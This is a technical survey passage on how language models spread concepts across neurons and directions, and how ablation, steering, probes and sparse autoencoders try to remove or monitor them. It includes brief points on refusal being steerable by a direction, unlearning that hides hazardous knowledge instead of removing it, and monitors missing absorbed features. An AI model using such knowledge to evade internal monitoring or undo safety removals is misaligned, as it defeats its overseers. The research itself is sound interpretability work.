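# Removing and monitoring concepts that language models represent in a distributed way

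## What a distributed concept is and how removing it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. What it has learned about gender, deception or virology is stored in its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, and shows up in its activations, the numbers it computes for each text. People who want to make such a model safer often choose one concept and try to remove it, suppress it or watch for it inside the network. Such a human-specified concept consists of a word and labelled examples, such as a thousand honest answers and a thousand dishonest ones. The network may not have a single internal variable that matches the word. If many neurons, several directions or several parts of the network carry the concept together, it is a distributed concept. Intervening on one of its carriers can leave most of the concept in place while damaging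 something else that uses the same carrier.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also have other, unidentified structures that cause refusals.

### The parts of a transformer

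Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

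A layer has two kinds of working parts. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. They run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. With h for the stream, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Inside the MLP block, a matrix maps the stream to a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on each entry by itself, and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream's size. Neurons, heads, MLP blocks and layers are all components, parts that an experimenter can switch off separately.

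This design affects how a concept can be removed. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it, so switching off a late component does not remove a copy of the concept that an early one has already written. The stream also has no preferred axes. If we rotated it, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same. We therefore have no reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything, so researchers look for a direction, a unit vector v whose projection h·v they take as a measure of the concept. MLP neurons are different, because ReLU acts on each one separately. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

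### Four senses of "distributed"

The oldest sense of "distributed" concerns single units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a local representation, which gives each entity its own unit, with a distributed one, which represents each entity by a pattern over many units and uses each unit in many patterns. They argued that distributed patterns are efficient. If each of n units responds to a round zone of radius r in a k-dimensional space of possible stimuli, the accuracy of the code grows as n·r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit becomes less specific. This works only while few stimuli are present at once.

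Hinton and his co-authors also counted it as a virtue that what such a network learns about one concept extends to similar ones. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed connections also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions, because the two apes are represented by similar patterns. Deleting a fact about chimpanzees ought to weaken the same fact about gorillas.

Zeroing neurons is an imprecise way to remove a distributed concept. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) describes a procedure that ranks the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute to a topic, then zeroes them from the top until about half the topic's weight is gone. This also removes part of the weight of every other topic that relies on those neurons. But a concept spread across every neuron may still lie along a single direction, in which case projecting out that direction removes all of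 it.

A concept can also occupy several directions, so that removing one leaves the rest. The usual test is to train a linear classifier for the concept, remove the direction it uses, and train a new classifier on what remains. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied this test to the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. In all three models, removing one direction from the token embeddings (the starting vectors) left a new linear classifier no better than chance and a nonlinear one near chance. So a concept can occupy a single direction, at least when it is a narrow property measured at the network's input.

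Components can also be redundant. Two attention heads may write the same information, or a later layer may recompute what an earlier one supplied, so switching off one of them changes little. When later components make up for the missing one within the same forward pass (one run of the network over a text), without any training, this is called self-repair. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points out that an experimenter who switches off units one at a time and sees no effect cannot tell whether the information is duplicated or spread across many units. To distinguish the two, the paper rebuilds a block's computation from a small number of operations. The block was redundant if a few operations restore the model's performance, and its code is distributed if performance returns only as more are added. In the model studied, early layers were redundant and late ones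 were distributed.

Single-unit methods can miss part of how a model represents a concept. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) identified 14 neurons for "dog" in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and switched them all off, and the model still generated dogs. Switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style, but those neurons also carried information about unrelated concepts.

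Finally, the problem may be that one word covers more than one concept. In ordinary English, "refused" describes both someone who declines to answer because they do not know and someone who declines because the request is harmful. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate directions for abstention and refusal. If a set of labelled examples mixes the two, averaging over it yields a blend, and removing that blend may remove neither cleanly. The experimenter then has to separate the two kinds of example, because a more precise removal method does not fix mixed labels.

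### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known explanation of why a network would share its neurons among concepts. They hypothesised that networks represent more properties of the input than they have dimensions by giving the properties directions that are almost at right angles. They called this superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one property is active, properties with nearby directions look slightly active as well.

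"Toy Models of Superposition" showed in very small networks that a model can store more properties than it has dimensions. An input x lists the strengths of several properties, each of which is zero most of the time. The network compresses the list to h = Wx, which has fewer entries, and then tries to rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five properties and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on how often the properties occur. If all are usually present, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rare, it can rebuild the list more accurately by storing more of them in directions that are not at right angles, because two seldom occur together and the ReLU, with a negative b, filters out the small false signals. When the properties are rare enough, the network stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

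The pentagon shows how removing one concept under superposition damages the others. Projecting out one of the five directions leaves its two nearest neighbours, 72 degrees away, with 95 per cent of their length, and the two farther ones, at 144 degrees, with only 59 per cent. The four remaining directions then lie on a single line, where they are much harder to tell apart. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions and typically far smaller overlaps between directions, but it also has far more properties to store.

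Superposition and distribution are separate ideas, as Elhage and colleagues noted. A code can involve every neuron in every input and still represent no more properties than it has dimensions, with each property's direction at right angles to the others. Any one property can then be removed without affecting the rest. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in these models, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each property to have its own. Researchers have since extended the idea from activations to weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats overlapping connections as a central obstacle to describing a whole model's circuits, as opposed to what the model does on one example.

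### Ablation and steering

To ablate a component is to switch it off, and there is more than one way to do so. If a is the component's output,

- zero ablation sets a to 0;
- mean ablation sets a to μ, its average over some reference texts;
- resample ablation, one of several variants in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), replaces a with the component's output on another, randomly drawn text.

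The choice between zero and mean ablation affects the result. A component's output consists of its average and a part that varies with the text. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation removes both (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). Later layers were trained with that average always present, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can give them inputs unlike anything from training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method for this reason. A large drop after zeroing may therefore overstate how much the component mattered for the concept. Mean ablation has the opposite weakness. In preliminary runs for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

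Directional ablation leaves the components running and removes one direction from the activations:

h ← h − (h·v)v

Since v has length 1, the projection of the new h on v is zero. To remove several perpendicular directions, one subtracts each projection in turn. If the directions are not perpendicular, one first computes the subspace they span and removes that, which is the general form in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026). Removing a direction at a single layer is seldom enough, because later layers can add it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction found at layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers of the model. One can also make the change permanent by projecting the direction out of the weight matrices, as *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does with a set of directions for a piece of knowledge.

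Steering adds a vector while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. The vector v is usually the average difference between activations on examples that show the behaviour and activations on matched examples that show the opposite. If adding v (steering) produces the behaviour, v is sufficient for it, and if removing v (ablation) stops the behaviour, v is necessary for it.

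A value of α is hard to interpret by itself because activations differ in length between layers and between models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the same α amounted to between 12 and 27 per cent of the stream's length across models of one family, and that this percentage had no clear relation to model size. They instead set α to a fixed fraction of that length. The effect then rose with strength up to a point and fell beyond it, as stronger pushes degraded the text.

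Concept erasure transforms activations so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer detect a concept in them. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or abilities. Representation engineering is the general term for reading and changing concepts through a model's activations.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a concept from activations. A linear probe computes a score a·h + b from the activations h and gives one answer if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. When Wu and colleagues forced on the single neurons that responded most selectively to a concept, the output got worse and the concept did not appear, whereas a direction across the whole population did steer the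 text. The neurons' selectivity was also partly an artifact of how they were chosen, since it fell to about a third in one representative model on examples not used to choose them.

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is another network, trained to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a long list z of strengths, most of them zero, a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ, and training minimises

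‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the strengths, punishes using many entries. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction. People then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most. (Researchers disputed in 2026 whether MLP neurons are readable enough to do without such a dictionary.)

Deleting a single feature can leave part of a concept in place. One reason is feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one trained on the same activations has several, for different breeds or for dogs in different kinds of text. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well, so we cannot tell from reconstruction how many dog variables the model really has. Deleting one feature from the larger dictionary removes only part of the dog concept. A related defect is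 absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature already includes its direction. A monitor that tracks only the general feature will miss those inputs.

### Leakage and damage

Every removal raises two questions: how much of the concept is left, and what else has changed.

Residual leakage is whatever remains of the concept after the intervention. A new probe may still detect the concept in the activations, or it may still affect behaviour, either in ordinary use or under prompts written to elicit it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, projecting out the fitted direction cut the number of derailed responses from 21 and 23 out of 50, in two halves of the experiment, to 9 and 5. The concept may also be inaccessible at first but easy to regain. The relearning test checks for this by fine-tuning the altered model briefly and measuring how much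 of the removed knowledge returns. A fair test needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, since any model learns something from new data. If the altered model recovers much faster, the training that altered it probably blocked access to the knowledge but left it in the weights.

Results at these levels can differ. A probe may find information that doesn't affect what the model writes, and a model that passes every behavioural test may fail them after a few more training steps.

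Collateral damage is the loss or change of anything that the intervention was not meant to affect. Fluency is the easiest to check, by testing whether the model still writes well and predicts ordinary text as accurately as before. Benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic test general ability. Damage to related behaviours is the hardest to check, because someone has to guess which behaviours are related. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) allowed a steering strength only if the loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks stayed within a fixed limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then kept the setting fixed and tested abilities that the limit did not cover. Some settings that met the limit still degraded those abilities. Finding no damage on a benchmark is therefore evidence only about that benchmark and perhaps closely similar ones.

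Neither measure means much alone. Anyone can reach zero leakage by wrecking the model, and zero damage by leaving it as it was.

### Why random controls are needed

Removing almost anything from a network can lower its performance, so a drop after removing a concept might reflect only the amount removed. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) checks for this by also removing the same number of random directions. The drop counts as evidence about the concept only if removing the concept's directions lowers performance more than removing the random ones.

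Comparing a removal with random removals of the same size can change what a test shows. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed information about grammatical relations from BERT, an older language model, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. One established method repeatedly trains classifiers and projects out what each of them finds. It made 779 projections, and accuracy fell from 94.1 to 8.7 per cent. But 779 random projections lowered accuracy even further, to 4.7 per cent, so the drop is not evidence that BERT depends on grammar. A method based on the differences between class averages removed only 41 directions. It lowered accuracy to 79.5 per cent, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0 per cent, so this smaller drop is evidence that BERT uses grammatical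 information.

A control intervention should also have a detectable effect on the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction left the number of derailed responses almost unchanged, at 19 and 23 out of 50. The ablation still changed the wording of 42 responses in one half and 44 in the other, so the derailment persisted even though the intervention affected the output.

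But a random direction is a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to everything of interest. For the 4-billion-parameter model in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), its cosine with the concept direction was about 0, give or take 0.02. Having more effect than a random direction shows only that the chosen direction matters for something. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks. On most tasks, zeroing that set did more harm than zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up. But with their main method of finding the sets, zeroing a task's own set harmed it only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the other tasks' sets. With sets of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The heads and blocks had passed the random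 control because they mattered for every task. A stricter control is a direction or set of components that matters for something else.

### A worked example

An artificial activation with four coordinates shows most of this at once. Let the concept z be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let w, also +1 or −1 with equal chance, be independent of it. The activation is

h = (z, z, zw, w)

Zero the first neuron, and the second still gives z. (Mean ablation does no better. The average of z is 0, so here the two operations are the same.) Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. The projection h·v is √2·z, and subtracting (h·v)v = (z, z, 0, 0) leaves

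h′ = (0, 0, zw, w)

Both copies are gone. Moreover, w averages zero whatever the value of z, so the mean of h′ is (0, 0, 0, 0) for both classes. A linear predictor can do nothing with that. Give it any score s = a·zw + b·w + c and charge it the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−zs)). This loss is convex in s, so its average over w is at least the loss at the average score, which is c for both classes. The best constant is c = 0, at a cost of log 2, and no choice of a and b improves on it. (*LEACE* (2023) proves the general theorem.)

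Yet z is still there in full. The product of the last two coordinates is zw·w = z, because w² = 1. A linear probe cannot multiply, but the next MLP block can recover z with two neurons:

ReLU(zw + w) + ReLU(−zw − w) − 1 = z

Even for linear probes, the result depends on the metric. No linear predictor can use this representation to lower its logistic loss. Yet the linear rule "answer +1 only if the last two coordinates add up to more than 1" is right for three of the four combinations of z and w, giving 75 per cent accuracy compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

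Steering also leaves the hidden copy unchanged. Adding αv with α = −2√2 to an activation with z = +1 changes the first two coordinates from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) but leaves the product of the last two at +1. Later layers then read opposite values of z, depending on which coordinates they use.

Removing a concept can also damage others. Suppose the model uses a unit direction u for something worth keeping, and u has cosine 0.6 with the removed direction v. Directional ablation turns u into u − 0.6v, whose length is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. A later layer that reads along u loses more than a third of the useful signal, because u·(u − 0.6v) = 0.64. Ablating a random direction that has cosine 0.02 with u would leave 99.98 per cent of u's length, so a random control gives almost no indication of the damage to expect when the removed direction overlaps with useful ones.

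## Factual recall: many neurons and backup components

Simple facts are convenient for testing ablation because each has one right answer, and the experimenter can measure how high the model scores it relative to other answers. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model computes the logits linearly from the residual stream after the last layer, apart from a final rescaling. The stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each component.

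We can measure a component's importance in two ways. Its direct effect d is its own term in that sum. Its total effect t is how far the logit falls when someone ablates the component and lets the rest of the network run. If no later component reacted, the two would be equal. But suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit for "Paris" and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5. Later components must have made up the difference:

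self-repair = d − t = 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5

Someone who looked only at t would conclude that the head hardly matters. (The total effect can also exceed the direct one, if later components were building on what the head wrote.)

### Backup heads and self-repair

Kevin Wang and colleagues found self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is in the prompt, so the model is copying a name, not recalling a stored fact. The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of these, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated all three together, the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only about 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers,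 took over the copying, though they had done little of it before.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes models to develop backup components. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which favors networks that can cope with missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout isn't necessary. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it, ablated its attention layers one at a time, and compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with the total effect of ablating that layer. For many layers, the total effect was much smaller. A later attention layer often compensated for the missing one. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation.

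Neither paper shows how common or how complete self-repair is on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families on text resembling their training data. They found self-repair throughout, but later components only partly restored the head's direct effect. The amount of repair also varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes overshot, leaving the correct token with a higher logit than before the ablation.

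Part of this repair doesn't depend on backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing one component's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are scaled up. If the size drops by a tenth, they grow by about 11 per cent. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling can restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally subtract the answer a head has written, and that subtract less when the head is removed.

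Removal is harder to plan because self-repair comes partly from rescaling, which has no specific location to ablate, as spare copies do. Recovery after further training, such as fine-tuning on deceptive text, is a separate problem.

### Where a fact is traced to and where it can be edited

Another approach is to locate the fact first and then edit only that location. The best-known method for locating facts is causal tracing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The experimenter adds noise to the vectors for the subject, here "The Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activation at only one layer and one token position. If "Paris" comes back, that activation carries enough information to produce it. Meng and colleagues found strong effects at middle-layer MLP blocks on the last token of the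 subject. They then edited facts by rewriting a weight matrix in one such block.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the strength of a layer's tracing effect did not predict how well edits to that layer worked. They traced each fact and edited it at various layers, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer mattered a lot, but once they knew the layer, the tracing result for the particular fact barely helped predict whether an edit would work. They also tried other goals, such as lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to removal. Even in the most favourable version, tracing explained only a few per cent of the variation in success.

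Tracing measures whether restoring a layer's activation is enough to bring the answer back. An edit has to make the model write a new answer strongly enough to override the old one, and many layers can do that because they all add to the same residual stream. So a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the old fact, or that the edit deleted it. Even when a trace is strong, ablating the traced layer may not remove the fact, since the same information may also reach the output by another route.

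### Many neurons behind one fact

The most direct recent evidence on how facts are spread over neurons comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows programme. Earlier work had mostly described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap also look at what it adds to the stream. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its column in the block's second matrix is wᵢ, then

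MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The vector wᵢ is the same for every text, and only its multiplier changes. Researchers can therefore check which words wᵢ makes more likely, and treat the neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. These two uses look unrelated when judged by the neuron's inputs, and an automatically generated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

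Shone and Dunlap then switched neurons off to see when the model would get a fact wrong. They usually had to change many neurons. But these neurons mostly stood for ideas related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

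An experimenter who wants to remove a fact can interpret the neurons that carry it and guess that ablating them will damage related facts first. But the low rate of unrelated concepts applies to a single moment. Across different texts, the "John" neuron supports two facts that share only a name, so switching it off to weaken one also removes some support for the other. Removal can also be incomplete even when the neurons are readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

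### The dispute over readable neurons

The study appeared during a debate over whether single neurons are good units for describing language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. The strongest claims come from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata treats each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

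These numbers differ greatly from earlier ones. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and acknowledges that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing".

The essay also argues that neurons seem to do several things because each one spreads from one use to related ones during training, not because of superposition. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Under superposition, networks pack unrelated concepts together because they seldom interfere, so ablating a neuron to remove one concept could damage almost any other. If neurons grow by association instead, the damage should be limited to concepts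 close to the target and easier to test for.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. An AI judge given a short description of a neuron could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating it, at least where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated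 roles.

The sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, testing how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, the share fell and the number rose, by between 1.4-fold (Granite) and 20-fold (Gemma).

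Some of the sparsity in Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective.

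Both sides can be right about their own measurements, because a large model can have mostly readable neurons and still use hundreds of thousands of them on each token. Neither count is the number of neurons per fact, since most of the neurons kept on a token presumably serve grammar, topic and other parts of predicting a word. A model whose average loss rises by 2.9 per cent could also have forgotten a rare fact completely, because a rare fact hardly affects an average over ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people outside the leading companies also cannot check whether the findings hold for models with non-public architectures.

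Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how neurons can be clean while directions in the residual stream are crowded. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and superposition in both would cause too much interference. Linsefors therefore expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity. If so, ablating neurons would avoid one kind of collateral damage that projecting directions out of the stream causes, but the experimenter would have to find many more neurons than directions.

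### Longer lists of parts

If one ablation leaves a fact in place, the obvious next step is to ablate more components. Li and Subramani's test of circuits (the sets of components that matter for a task) shows why it is hard to choose which ones. As the previous section described, the heads and MLP blocks they found for one task mattered about as much for other tasks, while sets of single neurons were much more specific. But the neurons that mattered also varied much more from example to example. Li and Subramani compared the components that mattered for each example with the task's common set, meaning those that mattered in at least half of its examples. A median of 88.6 per cent of the heads and blocks that mattered for one example belonged to the common set, compared with 3.9 per cent of the neurons.

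Using a fixed list therefore involves a trade-off. A list of heads and blocks covers most examples of the task, but removing them also damages other tasks. Removing a list of neurons does less damage elsewhere, but the list covers only a small part of what the model uses on any given example. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried features from sparse autoencoders, the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

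Zeroing the common neuron sets still lowered accuracy on most tasks. The exception was the name-copying task that led to the discovery of backup heads, where accuracy did not change. This is less surprising if attention heads perform most of the computation for that task, as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

The lists also depend on the method that produces them. Li and Subramani ranked components with two standard methods that estimate, without ablation, how much each component affects the answer. For the same task, the two methods' sets of heads and blocks had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One method's sets for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

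### Ablating at several depths

Instead of listing parts, one can remove a concept's direction from the stream at several depths. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied 17 concepts, including deception, sentiment and negation, each defined by about 250 pairs of sentences. At every layer Henry took the difference between the average activations of the two classes as the concept's direction. The separation between the classes, measured as the distance between their averages relative to their spread, typically rises and falls more than once through the model. A concept had 2.2 such regions on average, and within a region its direction turned a long way. The cosine between the first and last directions averaged 0.285, whereas two independent estimates at the same layer usually agreed to about 0.97. (The second figure comes from the layers where estimates are most reliable, so the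 comparison somewhat exaggerates the turn.)

A direction measured at one depth is often a poor guide to the same concept at another, so Henry gave each region its own direction. In three models, Henry then ablated every combination of regions for each concept that had more than one, and measured how much of the separation at the final layer disappeared.

| Model | Concepts tested | Mean gain from ablating all regions, compared with the best single one | Concepts where ablating all regions removed more |
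|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 15 | −0.103 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | −0.089 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | +0.061 | 13 |

Joint ablation helped on Qwen2.5-7B, but on the other two models it did worse than the best single site for every concept. Henry suggests this may be due to the method rather than to how the models store concepts. All the directions came from the unaltered model. Once the first ablation has changed the stream, the concept may lie along a slightly different direction at the next site, so projecting out the original direction would miss part of the concept. Measuring each direction again after the earlier ablations would correct for this, but Henry has not yet done so. Three models are also too few to say what sets Qwen apart.

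In 40 of the 42 cases, the best single site to ablate was the deepest one. This is consistent with later layers rebuilding the concept, since an ablation near the end leaves few layers to do so before the measurement. But ablating even the best site removed only part of the separation. In a related test on GPT-2 small, ablation left 12 of the 17 concepts more separated at the final layer than before. Henry measured only the activations, so these results don't show how ablation would change the models' answers.

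Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, did measure answers, and in one model they observed the rebuilding. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times on each token. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and it is trained so that the state at the end of each loop can be read directly as a prediction. For each word, the researchers computed a direction in the stream from the average effect of changes there on later states, and treated it as the direction for the corresponding concept. They then took prompts the model answered correctly and removed the direction for the concept the question was about.

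When this direction was removed in the second loop alone, all 42 correct answers stayed correct. Removing it in the second, third and fourth loops left 71 per cent of answers correct. A related experiment, which replaced one concept with another in the second loop instead of deleting it, shows how the ranking of possible answers changed in later loops. When the replacement failed, the new answer had typically risen to 7th place among all tokens by the end of the second loop. By the end of the fourth, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was back in first place.

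The later loops could restore one missing direction but not ten removed together. When Wang and Reid removed the ten word directions that best accounted for the state at each point, again only in the second loop, just 6 of the 42 answers remained intact. Removing ten directions for random words instead left 87 to 97 per cent of answers intact across the models tested. The ten best-fitting directions covered whatever the state contained at that point, so removing them was far less targeted than removing one concept.

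Removing directions in more places did not help in every architecture. Huginn-0125, which repeats a block of four layers 16 times, kept 17 of 28 correct answers whether the researchers removed the single direction only near the end of the repetitions or over a longer stretch. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, removing ten directions throughout a wide band of middle layers still left 64 per cent of answers correct, compared with 72 per cent for one direction.

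### What a null result can mean

If ablating a component leaves the answer unchanged, the ablation did not remove the fact, but this is much weaker evidence that the ablated component plays no part in recalling it. If either of two heads can supply the answer "Paris", ablating one head at a time will wrongly suggest that neither is involved. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have many more heads.

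Comparing direct with total effects catches some of these cases. If a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, later components probably compensate when it is removed. But the comparison can miss the backups themselves, because a backup may contribute little directly while the main heads are working, and ablating it alone changes little. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only after ablating the main ones.

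The scoring method may also produce a null result. If the logit for "Paris" is 3.0 above the next candidate's and an ablation lowers it by 0.5, accuracy stays the same even though the component mattered. Averaging can also hide effects, because self-repair falls short on some prompts and overshoots on others, and these cases partly cancel. Only a few per cent of the important neurons recur from one example to the next, so a neuron that is essential for one fact can have an average effect close to zero over a thousand prompts.

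Wang and Reid gave Huginn passages and asked who wrote them. The language of the passage was easier to read from the model's activations when the task made it relevant, but the model answered none of the eight author questions correctly, so an ablation could not lower its score, however much the model relied on what was removed. Researchers can also miss part of a concept because of how they choose a direction. Wang and Reid computed their directions from how the stream affects later predictions, so information that the model holds but isn't currently using contributes nothing to them. Ablating such a direction can leave that information intact, and the model may use it on a later prompt.

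## Gender and race: what erasing a direction guarantees

Much of concept erasure began with word embeddings, which language software used before large models. An embedding gives each word one fixed vector of a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar texts get similar vectors, so the vectors also reflect stereotypes in those texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove gender from them. They subtracted the vector for "she" from the one for "he", did the same with nine similar pairs, and took the main axis of the ten differences as the gender direction. They measured a word's bias by its projection on this direction, and set the projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. They also adjusted dozens of gendered pairs so that each neutral word was equally close to both members.

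By their own measure, the removal was complete. The analogies the embeddings produce also improved. Before the change, ten raters called the pairing of "midwife" with "doctor" biased, and nine said the same of "nurse" and "surgeon". Afterwards, eight raters still called "hostess" and "bartender" biased, but only two or three said so of several other pairs.

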